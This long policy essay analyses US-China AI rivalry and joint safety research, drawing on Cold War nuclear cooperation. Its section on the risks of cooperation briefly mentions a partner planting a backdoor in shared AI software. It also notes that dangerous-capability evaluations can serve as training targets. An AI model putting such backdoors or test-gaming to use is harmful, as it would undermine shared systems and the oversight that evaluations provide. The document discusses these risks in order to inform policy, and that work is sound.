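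Kreps's case for speed also assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have progressed. A fast race in secret would combine the dangers that worry them both. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors, expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, which would leave little opportunity to exploit a lead. Fearon is reassured by nuclear weapons instead, and his argument would hold even if the gap were wide. Mueller's reply, that a government can start a war over an advantage that does not exist, applies to both arguments. Officials and companies in the leading country should therefore avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for it.

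### When openness calms a rival and when it alarms one

Showing a rival the truth can prevent a war caused by false fears, but it can also cause one if the truth is worse than what the rival believed. In the example of the disputed territory, suppose the declining state thinks its rival's chance of winning next year is equally likely to be 55 or 60 percent. Peace is then worth about 3.03 on average, slightly more than the 3 it could get by fighting, so it waits. If the rival opened its labs and revealed that the figure was 60 percent, the declining state would attack.

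Now suppose it thinks the figure is equally likely to be 55 or 65 percent. Peace is worth only 2.8 on average, so it attacks without knowing the truth. If the true figure is 55 percent, openness would have prevented the war. In general, openness calms a rival that fears a bigger shift in power than is really coming, and alarms one that expects a smaller shift. (This differs from the effect of openness on safety effort, which depends on how decisive the race is.)

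Governments can choose what to reveal. Kreps suggests revealing test results and the amount of computing power in use, while companies keep their training data and model designs private. That would help correct wild guesses about a rival's progress. However, capability tests do not show what a government intends to do, and a promise not to use AI for conquest is hard to verify before the AI exists. Mueller adds that transparency can help an attacker, for example by showing which data centers matter most.

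For now, openness about AI progress should mostly calm relations between the United States and China, because a lead of six to nine months looks modest to anyone who does not expect it to grow. If AI that improves itself widened the gap quickly, Beijing would see from the same public measurements that it was running out of time. The United States could then try to reassure China by slowing down or sharing some of the gains. Hiding the results would be risky, because Chinese officials would notice that publication had stopped and would probably assume the worst.

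In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, governments narrow the gap by making all AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. The powers also deliberately keep the ability to destroy each other's computing capacity. With no country far behind, the motive for preventive war would be weak, and openness would reveal little to alarm a rival. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and anyone who wanted to build dangerous AI could read the published research too.

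## What joint AI research gives each side and what it leaks

American and Chinese researchers already share a great deal without any agreement between their governments. They write papers together, study at each other's universities and build on each other's models. A joint research program can leak only what the other side does not already have, so its risks depend partly on how much the two sides already learn from each other in these ways.

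### Papers that both countries write

Will Knight used OpenAI's coding model to search the author lists of 5,290 papers from the latest NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, for WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* (January 2026). He found that 141 papers, about 3 percent, had authors at institutions in both the US and China, compared with 134 out of 4,497 the year before. The number of joint papers grew by 5 percent, while the total number of papers grew by 18 percent.

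The longer-term trend depends on what one counts. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, using a different database, recorded a rise of about 3 percent in joint AI papers from 2020 to 2021, while joint research between the two countries in all fields fell by 5 percent.

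Chinese researchers can write more papers with Americans even as those papers become a smaller share of China's research. Suppose Chinese researchers write 1,000 papers, 100 of them with Americans, and a few years later write 2,000, 120 with Americans. Joint work has grown by a fifth, but its share has dropped from 10 to 6 percent. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers 496,577 papers from 1990 to 2021, reports a similar pattern. American researchers became more inclined to work with China, while China's rate of collaboration with the United States fell slightly after 2017.

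Much of that drop in share probably comes from the growth of Chinese science. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it examined. The share fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering, whereas one would expect the larger fall in engineering if fear of leaking secrets were the main cause. Politics still matters in AI, though. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a decline in international machine learning research between 2020 and 2024 to a fall in papers co-written by American and Chinese researchers. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

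Joint papers seem to be better than average. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, Scientific Reports, 2024) analyzed 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. It matched each joint paper with others from the same year that had the same number of authors and a last author (usually the head of the lab) at the same institution, then compared citations in the first two years. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors were cited more than purely Chinese ones throughout the period. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade but brought significantly more citations in the last five years.

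The result held among papers with the same last author, and when the researchers ignored citations from the lead author's own country. Joint papers also got into the top five AI conferences more often, where reviewers do not see the authors' names. But none of these checks shows that working together caused the improvement, because a scientist with an unusually promising idea may find it easier to attract a partner abroad. The data also stop in 2021, before the boom in large language models, and many of the most valuable methods developed since then have stayed inside companies.

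It is unclear which country needs the other more. American researchers had their largest gain in citations when working with China, while Chinese researchers gained more from working with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than from working with the United States. AlShebli and colleagues cautiously suggest that the United States might therefore lose more from a split. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) similarly concludes that China's growth in AI research came mainly from its own efforts and only secondarily from learning from abroad. An American ban on joint papers would therefore do little to slow China.

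Safety research is a small part of this. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics, lists 11,829 articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024. Chinese output grew by 365 percent in that period and American output by 66 percent. American work still has more influence. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from 2024, reports that 58 percent of the most cited articles had American authors and 20 percent had Chinese ones. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers since 2017, but most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

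### People and models that cross the Pacific

Much of the joint work depends on scientists who have moved between the two countries. AlShebli and colleagues found that after AI scientists moved from the United States to China, 54 percent of their papers had US-based co-authors, compared with 3 percent for similar scientists in China who had not made that move. Among scientists who moved the other way, 42 percent of papers had co-authors in China, compared with 1 percent for their peers.

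Most of the Chinese researchers who reached the United States have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. But even a few researchers who return can make a big difference. Yang Zhilin, who took a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University, went back and founded Moonshot AI.

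But fewer Chinese researchers are coming to the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. Of those with a first degree from China, 69 percent worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. Over the same three years, China's share of all authors rose from 27 to 41 percent, and the American share fell from 46 to 34 percent. If joint papers depend on people who have lived in both countries, they will probably become less common in the 2030s, even if neither government adds further restrictions.

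Microsoft Research Asia is a joint institution that has benefited both the United States and China. Bill Gates set it up in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits it with 612 papers written with universities for leading conferences, more than any other company lab. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which let information skip past some layers of a network, making much deeper networks practical to train. Nearly every large language model now uses the idea. Kaiming He later joined Facebook's research lab in the United States, and two of his co-authors joined Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company that the US government later sanctioned.

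Models and designs can spread between countries even when researchers don't move. Knight found that 292 of the NeurIPS papers with Chinese authors used the transformer, a network design from Google, and 106 used Meta's Llama models. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with American authors. The developers had published all three, so researchers could get them without a partner in the other country.

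This traffic continued in 2026 even as the two governments and their scientific bodies grew further apart. On March 23, the organizers of NeurIPS published a handbook that barred institutions under US sanctions. They reversed the rule four days later, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers, but Chinese scientific bodies had already withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. After the organizers apologized, the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers from the 2026 conference as achievements. In the autumn, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. By then Microsoft was selling access to a DeepSeek model through its cloud service.

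It is mostly too late for a government to keep published methods from its rival. A joint project can add what is not in the papers, such as working code, unpublished results, access to machines, and the practical knowledge that engineers pick up by working side by side.

### Four ways joint safety research can go wrong

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify four risks of joint work in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the most systematic attempt to sort safe topics from dangerous ones. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It might also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give the partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

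They then judge four areas of research against these risks.

| | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
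| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification methods let one party check what another says about its AI, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. They suit joint research because they confirm a claim rather than uncover something new. If an American lab says it used a certain number of chips for three months, a method for checking that number doesn't improve the model. The parties can also agree in advance on what the method will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

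Joint work on verification can still expose sensitive details. Engineers who design a device to check chips may need to know a lot about those chips, and an inspector in a data center might notice how its security works. A partner could also build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building devices that work without knowledge of the chip's design, publishing the whole system, and rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Publication suits verification unusually well because both sides have to trust the result.

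Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an "AI incident", rules on who must be told about one, or standards for protecting model weights from theft. Writing them mostly means organizing what everyone already knows, so little can leak. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages to look for common ground. Both countries' documents discuss problems such as unreliable systems and users who cannot tell how a system works.

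The main problem with protocols is political. Governments and companies have often used international standards to favor their own products, as with the telecommunications rules that Krasner studied. A protocol can also be so vague that signing it changes nothing.

Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips that two countries build for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Either partner could tamper with it, and the partners might have to describe their existing systems to connect them to it. One advantage is that a government would find it harder to hide a forbidden project on machines its rival also uses. Bucknall and colleagues worry much less about ordinary testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, which is already public.

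Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires expert knowledge of such weapons, which neither government wants to share. Testers also need to get the best possible performance out of the model, and the techniques they use to do this will work outside the test too. Someone who wants a model to have the dangerous ability can even use a good test as a training target. These problems don't arise when testing for false or biased answers, or when checking whether a model scored well only because it had seen the questions during training.

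These ratings are researchers' judgments, and nobody has tested them against actual projects. They also cover only the risks of cooperation, so the table is a good guide to where cooperation could start but a poor one to how much it would achieve. Protocols are rated least risky partly because the partners learn so little from each other, which may also limit the benefits. The two governments would probably learn more about the threats they share from evaluations of dangerous abilities than from a common definition of an incident.

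### How safety research makes models more capable

A capability spillover is an improvement in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research or joint work. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several working on safety, published an early version in 2017. They wanted a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write as a formula.

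In reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models, people usually compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model to produce answers the second scores highly. This makes a model less likely to insult users or help with crimes. It also makes the model much more useful. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach, and Chinese developers soon did too.

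Bucknall and colleagues give a second example from evaluations. Asking a model to "think step by step" before answering improved its results on many tasks. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that the phrase raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent. Evaluators who leave out such a technique will underestimate what the model can do, but sharing it with a rival also helps the rival get better results from its own models.

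Both techniques spread without a joint project because the researchers published them. Spillovers are therefore a problem for safety research in general, and cooperation adds to it only when the partners share something they would otherwise have kept secret. Who benefits also matters, because a method that improves every model equally leaves the gap between the two countries roughly unchanged but brings dangerous capabilities closer for both.

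### When developers spend safety on speed

A method that improves only safety can still fail to make the world safer because of what economists call risk compensation, in which people take more chances when an activity becomes safer. A driver with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. This usually cancels only part of the benefit, but in a race it can cancel all of it, because a developer who does not use the extra safety margin to go faster may lose to one who does.

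Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues in which developers can trade safety for performance. In a simple version, two developers each choose a level of performance, and the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster is that level times a danger rate, h. A developer gets 1 for winning safely and nothing otherwise. At first h is 2, and each developer chooses a performance of about 0.17, so the chance of disaster is 33 percent. Then safety researchers publish a method that cuts h to 1. If both developers kept their performance the same, the chance of disaster would fall to 17 percent.

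What the developers do next depends on how performance decides the winner. If a developer's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total performance, a developer with performance p facing a rival with performance q maximizes

p/(p + q) × (1 − hp)

When both developers do this, hp equals one third for every value of h. They double their performance, and the risk does not change. If only the gap in performance matters, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula with m = 6, the chance of disaster is 1 − 2h/m. That chance rises from 33 to 67 percent because both developers now go four times as fast.

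| | Performance | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 0.17 | 33% |
| After it, if shares of performance decide the winner | 0.33 | 33% |
| After it, if the gap decides the winner | 0.67 | 67% |
| After it, if nobody can go above 0.2 | 0.20 | 20% |

In general, total risk rises if developers increase performance by a larger factor than the method reduces the danger rate. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome possible but highly unlikely. It requires a method that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. Part or all of the safety benefit can be lost under much weaker conditions. The problem remains even if developers care about disaster. If each developer also counted a disaster as a loss of 1, the risk under the rule based on shares would be 20 percent both before and after the new method.

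The last row of the table shows the main exception. If developers are already close to the highest performance they can reach, they cannot use much of the gain to go faster, so most of it goes into safety. Modeling Cooperation oddly concludes that new safety methods may help most when companies do not care about safety, because such companies are already going as fast as they can. But in AI, new chips and training methods keep raising the highest performance that developers can reach, so this exception may not hold for long.

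A legal limit could do the same job more reliably. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the two approaches in a scenario where three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance to 53.6 percent. A common limit on the computing power labs may use to make AI more capable lowers it to 4.1 percent.

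Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario, so the exact figures mean little, but the size of the difference is more informative. Slowing down helps so much in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time, so researchers know more when each new level of capability arrives. If researchers learned little about safety in an extra month, going slower would only prolong the danger.

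Joint safety research isn't necessarily harmless. Even if two governments run an excellent program and publish everything, their companies could use the results to release models faster. Some results are harder to use this way. A method for checking how many chips a rival is using doesn't make anyone's model safer to push further, so it gives a racing developer little added safety to trade for speed.

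### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want the two governments to go much further by merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and giving the merged lab more money and computing power than any competitor has. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split roughly equally the computing power for running the model, since a country that could run 10,000 times fewer copies would still be far behind.

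Goldstein and Salib think AI disarmament has little chance, because countries that agree to build less AI give up new medicines and economic growth, whereas countries that agree to build fewer missiles can spend the money on something better. But countries can copy an AI model at almost no cost, unlike a missile. If the leader always shared its best model, the follower would catch up at once, and coming first would bring no military advantage.

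A simple promise to share would not be credible, because a country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose making the joint lab the best in the world. Each government would then know it had access to the most advanced AI without having to trust the other's promises.

If this worked, it would change the incentives in nearly every model of the race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country accelerates to improve its chance of developing AGI first. If both countries get the same system, coming first has no advantage, so even a small added risk is enough reason not to hurry. Gan gets a similar result for companies. If every lab published all its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

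A joint lab would also remove the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war tempting, and would keep either country from falling so far behind that it felt it had to gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the second point, though choices in an experiment are only loosely comparable to those of governments.

#### Secrecy

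The joint lab removes the reason to race only if no one can build a better model than the lab's, but it would make building one easier. Each government would receive the world's best model and could easily copy it to a secret site, add its own improvements, and have a better model than its partner. Splitting the computing power would not prevent this, because chips that run models can also train them.

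To rule out secret projects, the two governments would have to watch each other's data centers, and Goldstein and Salib do not explain how. If the governments could do this well, they could also enforce a limit on how fast they develop AI while keeping their labs separate, which would expose far fewer secrets. A joint lab therefore depends on verification at least as much as simpler agreements do.

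The joint lab is close to the worst case on Bucknall and colleagues' four risks. It would deliberately advance capabilities everywhere. The country that is behind would learn more from it, each government would see the other's best methods, and any employee could plant a backdoor in a system that both countries rely on. Goldstein and Salib regard the leaks between researchers as a benefit, since the aim is for the two countries to advance together. Their view is consistent, but the leading country would have to give up its lead before it knew whether the arrangement would last.

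#### Control

Washington would be especially reluctant to accept the equal split of computing power. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity. If China has one unit and the United States seven, an equal split gives each four. The United States loses three units and China gains three, which is a zero-sum transfer in the short run. The United States would also have to abandon its chip export controls. It might accept if it expected a benefit such as a much lower risk of war, and valued that benefit more than most of its present advantage.

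The partners would also have to decide who can stop a training run or delay a release. If each had a veto, a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could halt the lab's work, but if neither did, the more reckless partner could set the pace. A government that can adapt its national version of the base model to its political values can also adapt it for weapons or surveillance. If one side walked out, both would keep copies of everything developed up to that day and could start racing from there.

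#### Delay

Large international projects are often slow. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that China, the United States, Russia and other partners are building in France, is nine years behind schedule. Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. The International Space Station went better, but no member could have gained a decisive military lead by leaving to build its own station.

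A joint AI lab has to stay ahead of everyone else to do its job, so delay would be welcome only if everyone else slowed down too. The lab would not start in front, because by December Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and Moonshot was ahead of DeepSeek. The two governments would have to hold back or absorb Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and the rest, which would require a kind of control over private companies that neither has yet tried to use for this purpose.

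The proposal to merge two of the most valuable companies in AI is poorly timed in a year when a conference handbook could provoke a national boycott. It is more useful for describing what would remove the motive to race than as a plan the two governments could begin now.

#### A smaller version

Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared computing cluster for safety research, similar in spirit to CERN, the European physics laboratory. It could start with old chips and public models, and serve as a test site for verification methods. It wouldn't change the race between the two countries' labs, so it would achieve much less than Goldstein and Salib hope for, but the losses would also be much smaller if it failed.

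Developers may use cheap computing power to improve performance rather than safety, however. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models what happens when a government lowers the price of computing for AI developers. The effect depends on whether extra computing power does more for safety or for performance. Subsidizing a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often helps, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful can make things worse. Partners in a shared cluster would therefore need rules on what people may run there and a way to check compliance.

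### When joint research lowers risk

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, support both competition and cooperation, but they argue that safety and capability are too closely connected for the two countries to share everything about safety and compete on everything else. Human feedback is a good example of this connection. Governments would do better to judge each project by what its results would let people do.

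A project is most promising if its results do more to reduce danger than to improve performance. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States pay for large-scale fixes to weaknesses in widely used open-source software. The fixes would make either country harder to hack without making anyone's AI more capable. Joint research on how to bring out a model's hacking skills could also help defenders, but the findings would help attackers immediately.

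The gains also have to be reasonably even, or one side will refuse. Suppose joint testing for dangerous abilities would be worth 3 to China and 1 to the United States, because American testers know more. Under the relative-gains test, the United States would refuse if k, the weight each government puts on the other's gain, were above one third. Both would accept a shared system for reporting AI incidents worth 2 to each at any k below 1. The leader can still share something unilaterally if it gains from the rival being safer, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear launches.

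The partners should also be able to stop without losing much. After a quarrel, both can still use a published checking tool or a finished reporting standard. If they abandon a half-built lab, however, they lose the use of it, and each side has to worry about which shared secrets the other took home. This favors short projects with results that both sides can inspect for themselves.

Even a project that meets all these conditions may achieve little if developers are free to use every safety gain to develop AI faster. A limit on the speed of development could prevent this, but neither government is likely to accept one unless it can check that the other is complying. That is a reason to begin with joint research on verification.

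## What Soviet and American technical cooperation achieved

In 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists did joint research on verification, and each side measured the explosive force of a nuclear test in the other's country. By then, the two governments had been sharing small amounts of knowledge about nuclear weapons and how to control them for 25 years. Their decisions about what to share and what to withhold provide some of the best evidence on whether rivals can work together on a dangerous technology without helping each other win.

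### Locks on nuclear weapons

Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied air bases in Europe, some of them loaded on aircraft with foreign pilots. At one German base, American inspectors found that the only safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The remedy was the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The simplest PALs were three-digit combination locks, and others were switches that interrupted the arming circuit. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) sets out a crash program to fit PALs to American weapons in Europe.

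The United States seems to have told the Soviet Union about the locks almost at once. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech, which he published the next year as *Arms Restraint in Military Decisions*. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), dates the sharing to 1961–63. Bucknall and colleagues say the United States passed on basic designs, which were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. According to another account, the Americans first approached the Soviets in 1971, and the Soviets weren't interested. Both dates could be right if officials described the idea in the early 1960s and offered more detail later.

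As the locks improved, the United States had more to keep secret. By the mid-1960s, its designers were placing them deep inside the weapon, so that anyone who tried to bypass the lock would disable the bomb. A full explanation of such a lock could reveal how the bomb works.

American commanders raised the strongest early objections because they did not want locks on their own weapons. They later accepted the locks, partly because they could spread locked weapons more widely in a crisis without losing control of them, so even locks can encourage people to take more risks.

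The effect of the sharing is unclear. Ding reports a belief that the Soviet Union had similar locks by the end of the 1960s. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says only that they arrived "much later" than the first Soviet weapons. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, writes in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the Soviets relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". But according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), a Soviet expert told American senators that year that tactical weapons had fewer mechanical and electronic locks than strategic ones, which implies that both kinds had some by then. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose?* says most Soviet tactical weapons had electronic combination locks. None of this evidence shows that the Soviets got the idea from McNaughton.

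They had good reasons of their own to want tight control. According to Podvig, the Soviet military kept its early warheads in separate stores, and its bombers never went on patrol with nuclear weapons aboard. When Soviet engineers designed a new command system in the late 1960s, they aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Moscow never tried to explain these procedures to Washington, although they might have eased American fears of a surprise attack. (Podvig doubts that Washington would have believed the explanation.)

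The American disclosure was still a sensible bet. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, and both countries would have suffered from an unauthorized Soviet launch, so the United States gave up almost nothing for a chance to become safer. That reasoning works even for a government that cares greatly about relative gains.

### Why some safety technology is easier to share

Ding compares the Soviet case with American dealings with Russia after the Cold War, China in the 1990s and Pakistan around the turn of the century. He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can help even an enemy with a simple device, because a general description is enough. A complex system takes practical knowledge that engineers pass on by working together, which exposes secrets on both sides and so requires trust. The United States shared successfully with the Soviet Union because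 the early locks were simple, and with Russia because the two countries' scientists had built working relationships. It largely failed with China and Pakistan, where the technology was complex and those relationships were weak.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the success of sharing with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between experts, and recommends regular talks with Chinese experts now so that cooperation is possible later. This explanation fits Russia in the 1990s better than it fits 1962, when a public speech was enough. If Ding is right, governments can share the simplest safety methods without years of dialogue first.

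According to RAND, American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that Washington had paid for other security measures but held back the locks, partly to protect American design secrets. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden "kill switch".

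Cooperation with China began more promisingly. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science and power and was eager to learn, while the United States led in both and wanted to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. In Beijing in 1998, scientists from the two countries' laboratories jointly demonstrated ways to guard and count nuclear material. The next year, a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory program ended.

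Official work on nuclear security later resumed, and the two governments opened a joint training center near Beijing in 2016. The official work has since stopped again. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says strategic competition has "derailed official engagement" (NTI 2026), though experts from both countries met at the center in July.

### Scientists and the treaty on missile defense

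The Pugwash meetings, first held in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They exchanged arguments about weapons, not weapon designs. At the 1964 meeting in India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. A country that wants 100 warheads to reach their targets must fire 200 if its rival builds a defense that stops half of them, so both sides spend more and neither is safer.

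Many Soviet officials found the argument against missile defense perverse, because defending a city seemed obviously good. Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument when US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put it to him in June 1967. But in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists a large share of the credit, arguing that Pugwash and a smaller Soviet-American study group carried the idea to Soviet scientists who had access to their leaders. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the leadership in a secret letter to accept the American proposal. Skeptics can point to more ordinary motives. Soviet leaders had reason to fear losing a race in defenses, because their system around Moscow worked badly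 and the United States announced its own defense program in September 1967.

These explanations are compatible. American pressure gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, and the scientists offered a theory of why both sides would gain from a limit. It is hard to measure how much the theory mattered, since the leaders might have reached the same treaty to save money.

In 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee on internal security described the Pugwash meetings as an opening for Soviet propaganda. The suspicion had some basis, because Soviet delegates needed their government's permission to attend and could not openly depart from its policies. But their ties to officials also made them useful, because scientists without access to the Kremlin would have had little effect on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build a larger missile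 defense.

### A treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The two governments also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also encourages countries to exchange biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful purposes.

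Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that made vaccines and secretly worked on weapons. The whole Soviet program came to employ tens of thousands of people (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat.

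Contact between scientists at first made the Soviet cover story more credible. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to argue that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading supporter of the ban on biological weapons, thought this plausible. After the Soviet collapse, Meselson took a team to the city to investigate. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility.

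By then a Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit suspect sites, but the visits broke down within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories.

Secrecy and deception on the American side may have made matters worse. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own biological program. If Soviet leaders believed this, they had another reason to cheat.

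The convention failed partly because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so neither satellites nor friendly visits could show which a site was making. Biopreparat also drew on advances in genetic engineering that Western scientists had published openly. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, and the convention gave it very little protection because there was no way to check compliance.

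### Measuring each other's explosions

The problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was verification. It bans underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified the treaty by the mid-1980s, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it.

Americans estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic waves recorded by distant instruments. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a legal test of 150 kilotons might be measured as anything from 75 to 300. Many seismologists thought the administration's estimates were also too high, because the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy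 of Sciences to place seismometers near the site.

The two governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment. On August 17, 1988, a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on September 14 an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments on the surface tracked how quickly the cable shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave, from which the team could calculate the force of the explosion. The administration said the method was accurate to within about 30 percent, which would put a 150-kiloton test between 115 and 195 kilotons.

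A cable that close to a bomb might also pick up signals about its design, so the later rules let the host country use a device that blocked them. Each side learned how powerful the other's explosion was and how its test site worked, without learning how to build a better bomb.

Some American seismologists objected that the cable was unnecessary. A 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, concluded that seismometers could be about as accurate as the cable once the two sides had calibrated them. Critics suspected the administration of insisting on the cable to delay a complete test ban.

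In June 1990 the two governments signed detailed rules for checking the treaty, and it came into force that December. Much of the credit belongs to political change. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had already decided to improve relations, and the two governments had agreed on the 150-kiloton limit 14 years before the experiment. The joint work removed an excuse for not ratifying the treaty and showed that inspectors could work beside a rival's bomb without seeing inside it.

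### The laboratories after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists went months without pay, and Western governments feared that someone would steal nuclear material or hire the people who knew how to use it. In February 1992 the heads of Russia's two weapons laboratories visited their American counterparts at Livermore and Los Alamos, who soon visited them in Russia. Some of the scientists already knew each other from the 1988 experiment. In 1993 Russian and American scientists began joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields, a subject the Russians could teach the Americans much about.

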